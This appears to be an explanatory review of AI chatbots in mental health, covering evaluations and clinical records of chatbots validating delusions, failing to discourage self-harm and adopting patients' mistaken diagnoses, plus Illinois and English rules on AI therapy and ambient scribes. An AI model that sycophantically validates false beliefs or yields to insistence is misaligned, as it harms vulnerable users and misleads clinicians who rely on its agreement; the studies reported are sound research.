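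Long conversations made some problems worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation. A company that tests its model only on short exchanges would underestimate the danger to people who talk to it for hours.

The rates come from unusually dangerous conversations, so they don't mean that GPT-5.4 encourages delusions in one chat out of six. The tested models also had to continue from another chatbot's bad replies, which they might never have written. The test left out the memory features of consumer products, which could raise or lower the real risk. The scores GPT-5.1 assigned matched human judgements about 78% of the time, which is good enough to distinguish 16% from 70% but less reliable for small differences.

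### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. The table applies the earlier shares to that total. It also gives the company's scores for GPT-5 on conversations chosen to be difficult, before and after an October 2025 update.

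| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 900 million | Acceptable replies, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 | 27% → 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 77% → 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 50% → 97% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. The numbers also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because many of its hundreds of millions of users will be psychotic or suicidal for other reasons.

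OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can greatly change estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. If 700 of a million users showed such signs, a detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users would produce 630 correct flags and 999 false ones. The total, 1,629, would be more than twice the true number.

The replies have probably improved, but the size of the improvement depends on OpenAI's own definitions of a good answer. The company asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements, so even experts often disagree about what ChatGPT should have written.

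### Harm in psychiatric records

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings of them in the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region. The notes of 126 patients contained such a term, and for 38 of these patients, the notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use. Eleven of the 38 cases mainly involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders.

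In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use seemed to have made their symptoms worse. In 18 cases, the chatbot had apparently amplified existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among psychotic patients who had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

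Neither search can show how common such harm is. Clinicians in Denmark did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and a search of notes finds only what someone wrote down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, thinks the known cases are a small fraction of the total, which is plausible.

The Vanderbilt team writes that its rate of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. But the Vanderbilt rate is the share of patients with a documented harm over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates are shares of users and messages in a typical week, so their similarity is little evidence that any of them is right.

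Causation is even harder to establish. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep two hours a night and talk to anyone or anything that responds, including a chatbot. Heavy chatbot use could therefore be an early symptom, a cause of further deterioration, or both. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, describes the chatbot as an influence on the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, but not as the main cause of the psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the published cases can suggest mechanisms but can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

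The timing of the Vanderbilt cases is also inconclusive. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits that model's reputation for sycophancy. But more than half of the period the researchers searched came after the release, and chatbot use was growing throughout.

Clinicians' accounts add detail but don't solve these problems. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises New York Times interviews with more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. A forensic psychiatrist in California evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in a year and said chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of them. A Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients whose delusions had escalated. Some of them may also be among the 28 in the record search.

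Moore and colleagues note that in 2025, 42 US states demanded that AI companies guard against sycophantic and delusional output. Several states have since sued OpenAI. Private plaintiffs have sued too, and in early 2026 a court brought some of their cases together in California. OpenAI has responded to the private suits by saying that initial filings often leave out important circumstances and that people should reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court.

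### Evidence that chatbots help

The Danish notes described constructive use almost as often as harm. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 had used them for practical tasks. Helpful use may be even less likely than harmful use to appear in a patient's record, because a psychiatrist has little reason to write down that a patient understood her diagnosis better after asking ChatGPT to explain it.

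Ordinary use also looks very different from the conversations in DelusionEval, which came from a collection of more than 390,000 messages. In the survey by Bernaerts, 73 Belgian students used chatbots for support. None did so daily, and about two-thirds did so rarely. Four in five said their conversations usually lasted less than 15 minutes, and only 10 found them unhelpful. If long conversations carry most of the risk, most of these students may face little of it.

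Users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a chatbot helps them, because people also prefer advice that makes them less willing to repair a relationship. Østergaard wants chatbots for psychotherapy and for education about mental illness to be tested in controlled trials as rigorous as those for other treatments. A trial could give some patients an assistant that challenges mistaken beliefs and others the usual assistant, then measure symptoms instead of satisfaction ratings.

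Such an assistant could still be warm. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a friendly tone did no harm by itself. But developers may find it hard to train for warmth alone. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models trained to be warmer validated incorrect beliefs more often.

### When the prompt already contains a diagnosis

Manoranjan and colleagues tested what happens when a patient insists on a wrong diagnosis. They gave nine models 1,391 medical cases, written in the first person, and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then repeated a mistaken belief in three further messages without adding any symptoms, so a change towards that belief had no medical justification.

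On average, the models made the patient's belief their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that belief was close to the correct diagnosis. In these close cases, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which the paper describes as the free models of the two most widely used chat assistants. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted a disease the researchers had made up, while the older Gemma 3 accepted one in half of its conversations. Patients who said they had a rare disease and that doctors had dismissed them for years persuaded the models 43.0% of the time.

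The models' answers were less stable than the rate of adopting the patient's belief suggests. In the close cases, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis 41.5% of the time, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had put first. A patient who expressed doubt without suggesting a diagnosis changed the models' answers more often than most of those who named one. Many of the cases were very difficult, so some changes may have replaced one wrong answer with another.

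A model might defer more to psychologists than to patients because psychologists use technical terms and sound like experts. Many psychologists already ask these assistants work questions, but no study appears to have tested whether the assistants endorse a wrong psychiatric diagnosis that a clinician suggests.

The closest evidence comes from other branches of medicine. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians' initial diagnoses influenced the AI's list even though it was instructed to disregard them. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, varying the narrator's perspective and the emotion in the question. The wording affected each model differently. For example, when the question expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude hedged in 19.4% of cases instead of changing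 its recommendation. No wording consistently brought the models closer to the experts' decisions.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* uses a test that psychiatric researchers could adapt. Each model answers a neutral question about a case, then answers versions that suggest a wrong diagnosis, some of which attribute it to an authority. The failure is clearest when a model answers the neutral question correctly and then accepts the wrong diagnosis. Psychiatric researchers could use written cases in which specialists agree that the patient has bipolar disorder, and suggest borderline personality disorder in the prompt.

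Such a test would show how much an assistant's agreement is worth:

odds after it agrees = odds before × (chance it agrees if she is right ÷ chance it agrees if she is wrong)

Suppose a psychologist is 60% sure of her diagnosis. If the assistant agrees with 95% of correct suggestions and 20% of wrong ones, she should be 88% sure after it agrees with her. If it agrees with 80% of wrong ones instead, she should be only 64% sure. Both assistants' replies could be equally fluent and confident, so she can't tell from a reply which kind she is using.

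She may also give the reply too much weight because she thinks software is neutral. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on people who saw its source as more objective.

Asking "are you sure?" won't help much, because simple doubt easily changed the models' answers. A psychologist could instead describe the case without naming a diagnosis and ask what evidence would count against each possible diagnosis. She could also ask the same question in two separate chats, suggesting bipolar disorder in one and borderline personality disorder in the other. If the assistant endorses both, its agreement shouldn't affect her diagnosis.

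## Illinois bans AI therapy and permits AI paperwork

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bans therapy by software but lets licensed professionals use AI for support tasks, including writing notes. Since 1 August 2025, psychologists in the state have had to follow the act when they ask a chat assistant about a patient's diagnosis. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois alongside Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

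### What the act allows

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054* defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. Only a licensed professional may provide it. The act doesn't cover religious counselling, peer support or public self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy.

The act divides the permitted uses of AI into two groups. Administrative support covers scheduling and reminders, billing, insurance claims, and messages about practical arrangements that contain no therapeutic advice. Supplementary support covers client records, including therapy notes, as well as finding referrals and analysing anonymised data on clients' progress. The professional keeps full responsibility for everything the tool produces, and she may not let AI:

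1. make therapeutic decisions independently
2. communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes reassuring them
3. produce treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations that she hasn't reviewed and approved
4. detect emotions or mental states.

Under the Illinois act, a psychologist needs a client's written consent to use AI for supplementary support only if she records or transcribes the session. She must first tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and the client can withdraw it. *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in mental health therapy*, an article by the law firm Holland & Knight on Mondaq, incorrectly states that all supplementary support needs written consent. If a psychologist types her own summary of an unrecorded session into ChatGPT and asks for a progress note, the act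 doesn't require written consent, although privacy law still applies.

Psychiatrists appear to be exempt from these rules because the definition of "licensed professional" excludes physicians. A psychologist and a psychiatrist who use the same AI scribe at the same clinic could therefore have different obligations to the same patient.

### Complaints, penalties and proposed changes

The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. Its professional licensing department investigates complaints, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. No penalty appears to be public yet.

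Complaints may work against a chatbot that advertises itself as a therapist, since anyone can see the advertisement, but they are less likely to expose a problem in a therapy note written with AI. A client who reads that he seemed "guarded" can't tell whether his psychologist noticed this or her software inferred it.

A 2026 bill in the Illinois General Assembly, HB 5003, would exempt supervised research on AI therapy at academic medical centres but leave the rules on paperwork unchanged. It went back to the Rules Committee on 27 March, the day of a cancelled hearing, according to the General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5003* (2026). California nearly adopted a law like Illinois's existing one. Its bill also allowed AI for support tasks and barred it from detecting emotions, according to *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk* from Becker's Behavioral Health. The bill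 passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

### Four tasks, from scheduling to diagnosis

Scheduling software can offer a client an appointment without written consent. But if the client replies that he feels too low to leave the house, the software would break the law by trying to comfort him, because emotional support counts as therapeutic communication.

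A draft progress note is also clearly allowed, with written consent if the psychologist records the session.

An inferred mental status examination is much harder to classify. It is part of the client's record, which AI is allowed to help prepare, but the ban on detecting emotions or mental states has no exception for findings that a professional reviews. The act doesn't define "detect", so the ban could cover only software that analyses faces or voices for signs of emotion, or it could cover any AI scribe that writes "anxious" when the client never said he was. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the licensing department, told the Daily Herald that he would look at "the letter of the law", but the wording supports either reading.

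A diagnosis suggested by AI is probably lawful if the psychologist makes the final decision. The law firm HeplerBroom's summary, *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*, interprets the act as letting AI generate recommendations or plans for a professional to review. But the exception for reviewed output doesn't mention diagnoses, and depression is arguably a mental state. If the department took that view, the psychologist's approval wouldn't make the suggestion lawful.

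A scribe can do several of these things in one paragraph. Suppose a draft contains "Client reports sleeping four hours a night. Affect blunted. Recommend weekly cognitive behavioural therapy." The remark about sleep is an ordinary record of what the client said. "Affect blunted", meaning that the client showed little emotion, may be illegal even if the psychologist agrees. The recommendation is legal once the psychologist approves it.

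The strictest rule may therefore apply to observations, although Roth and Ayers think clinicians are most likely to adopt the software's view in diagnostic reasoning. There is still a case for being strict about observations, because a psychologist can weigh a recommendation against her own reasoning, but someone who later reads her notes will assume that "affect blunted" describes something she saw.

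### What changed in England

English rules on ambient scribes became more permissive on 29 July 2026. Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare* explains that, under NHS guidance from April 2025, a scribe that used generative AI to summarise consultations could count as a medical device. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 scribes on sale to UK clinicians in November 2025. Suppliers explicitly described only nine as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk category. Some of the others may not have needed to register, so the count doesn't show how many suppliers broke the rules.

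Whether a product is a medical device currently depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK medical device regulator, gives nine examples in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). A scribe that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, even if it uses a language model, but one that suggests diagnoses or treatments is. An ordinary summarising tool also becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even if a disclaimer elsewhere says otherwise.

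Roth and Ayers wrote that regulators had not yet addressed whether diagnostic reasoning could make a documentation tool a medical device. Their paper was already with its publisher when the MHRA answered that question for Great Britain, but none of the MHRA's examples covers an inferred mental status examination. The summarising scribe in its examples adds nothing "beyond what was discussed during the encounter". A scribe that enters "normal psychomotor activity" does add a finding, though the finding isn't clearly a diagnosis. The MHRA doesn't automatically treat an unintended output as a new purpose, so a manufacturer might call the finding a mistake. That argument would be weak if the manufacturer had built the field into its psychiatric template.

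| Task | Illinois, for professionals the act covers | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Allowed | Not a medical device |
| Draft progress note | Allowed, with written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed | Not a medical device if a clinician reviews it |
| Inferred mental status examination | Possibly banned, even with review | Unclear |
| Suggested diagnosis | Probably allowed with review | Medical device |

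Illinois also places the main burden on the professional, while Great Britain places it on the manufacturer. Illinois sets no standards for companies that make AI scribes. In Great Britain, a manufacturer needs certification from an approved outside body before selling a tool that provides a diagnosis or decisive information for making one.

### Duties that apply to every NHS scribe

An AI scribe that isn't a medical device must still meet NHS safety standards. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the supplier must document the product's clinical risks, add safeguards against misuse, and provide evidence of real benefits in the kind of NHS service that will use it. Suppliers can then apply to join a national registry. But the registry is self-certified, as Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* notes, and NHS England checks submissions only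 for completeness and doesn't endorse any of the products.

The hospital or clinic is responsible for much of the remaining work. It has to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep its own hazard log, assess the effects on patients' privacy, train staff, and make sure that users approve each output before anyone acts on it. It also has to audit notes and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. These requirements apply even to pilots of up to four months.

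NHS England lists automation bias among the risks, but its guidance doesn't ask clinics to measure how many errors their reviewers miss. This matters more now that summarising scribes fall outside device law. Manufacturers of medical devices must report serious incidents to the MHRA, but if a scribe that isn't classed as a device repeatedly drops patients' remarks about suicide, its users have to notice the pattern and report it themselves. England's health safety investigator has opened an investigation, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

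### A suicide risk assessment that is missing from the note

Suppose a psychiatrist spends ten minutes asking a patient about suicidal thoughts, access to pills and who he could call at night, then judges that he can safely go home. The AI scribe's draft reduces this to "discussed coping strategies". She signs it at the end of a long clinic, and three weeks later the patient kills himself.

Under American malpractice rules, the physician who signs a note is fully responsible for its contents. Roth and Ayers argue that the psychiatrist in their hypothetical example could be liable even though her care was good, because the note doesn't show that she did what a reasonable psychiatrist would have done. A court might accept other evidence, such as the recording, but if the software deleted it once she signed, she may have lost her best defence.

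In England, a claim might fall on the NHS trust, the public body that runs the hospital. NHS England describes liability for AI tools as "largely uncharted". A trust can't hand its duty of care to a software company, so it may have to pay if nobody else is clearly liable or the supplier's cover is too small. It could then try to recover the money from the supplier, but success could depend on the contract and on who designed the template, since trusts can write their own.

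A simple check could prevent some of these cases. The MHRA says a tool may remind clinicians about potentially missing data without becoming a medical device, so a scribe could probably warn that the risk section is empty. But NHS England wants suppliers to limit the risk that users will prompt a scribe to point out what was missing from the consultation itself, especially if the scribe isn't a registered device. The message "You haven't recorded a risk assessment" seems acceptable under both documents, but "You should have asked about suicide" may not be.

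### What patients agree to

Patients often consent to a recording "to assist with documentation". Roth and Ayers point out that these patients may not realise the same software can fill in a mental status examination, suggest a diagnosis or propose treatment. They compare the software's role with that of a trainee doctor supervised by a senior doctor. Patients generally know when a trainee is involved, and the senior doctor can question the trainee's reasoning. An AI scribe may also answer questions about its draft, but its answers are more generated text. Patients also cannot judge whether the draft has influenced their psychiatrist's thinking.

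Patients' comfort with AI depends on the task. Roth and Ayers cite a single-site study of 103 patients and 18 clinicians, in which 63% of patients were comfortable with AI for routine notes, 43% with AI support for treatment planning and 30% with AI support for diagnosis. So at least 33% were comfortable with AI for notes but not for diagnosis, a preference that a form with one signature can't record.

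NHS England advises services to tell patients what they are recording, what the output will be, who will use it and how it will be stored, and to give patients a chance to object. Illinois requires the "specific purpose" of the tool in writing. A form that mentions only "writing your notes" might technically satisfy either rule without telling patients that the tool also suggests a diagnosis. Roth and Ayers want consent to cover observations and diagnostic impressions too. A clinic could do this by giving each function its own consent box, provided the software let it switch the functions off separately.

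### How strictly to regulate AI paperwork

There are good reasons not to regulate note-writing like therapy. A clinician can correct a draft before it affects anyone, and she has reason to because she is licensed and liable. Scribes can also relieve exhausted staff. According to Roth and Ayers, the first randomised trial of commercial scribes found that they modestly reduced documentation time and improved burnout, but occasionally introduced clinically significant inaccuracies. If approved scribes were expensive or hard to get, some clinicians would probably paste session notes into a general chat assistant instead, with fewer checks.

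But this approach depends on review, and neither Illinois nor England requires anyone to test whether that review works. Illinois doesn't define "review and approval", so a quick read and a click may be enough. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, most physicians missed each planted error. Clinicians who could face a lawsuit may read more carefully than participants in an experiment, but being liable won't help them remember a remark they have forgotten. Liability also takes effect only after someone has discovered the harm.

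Regulators could keep scribes widely available and still require evidence that review works. They could make large providers check signed notes against recordings and publish the results, although the providers would need patients' consent to keep the recordings longer. A psychologist working alone couldn't run such an audit, but the company that sells her the scribe could run one across all its customers.
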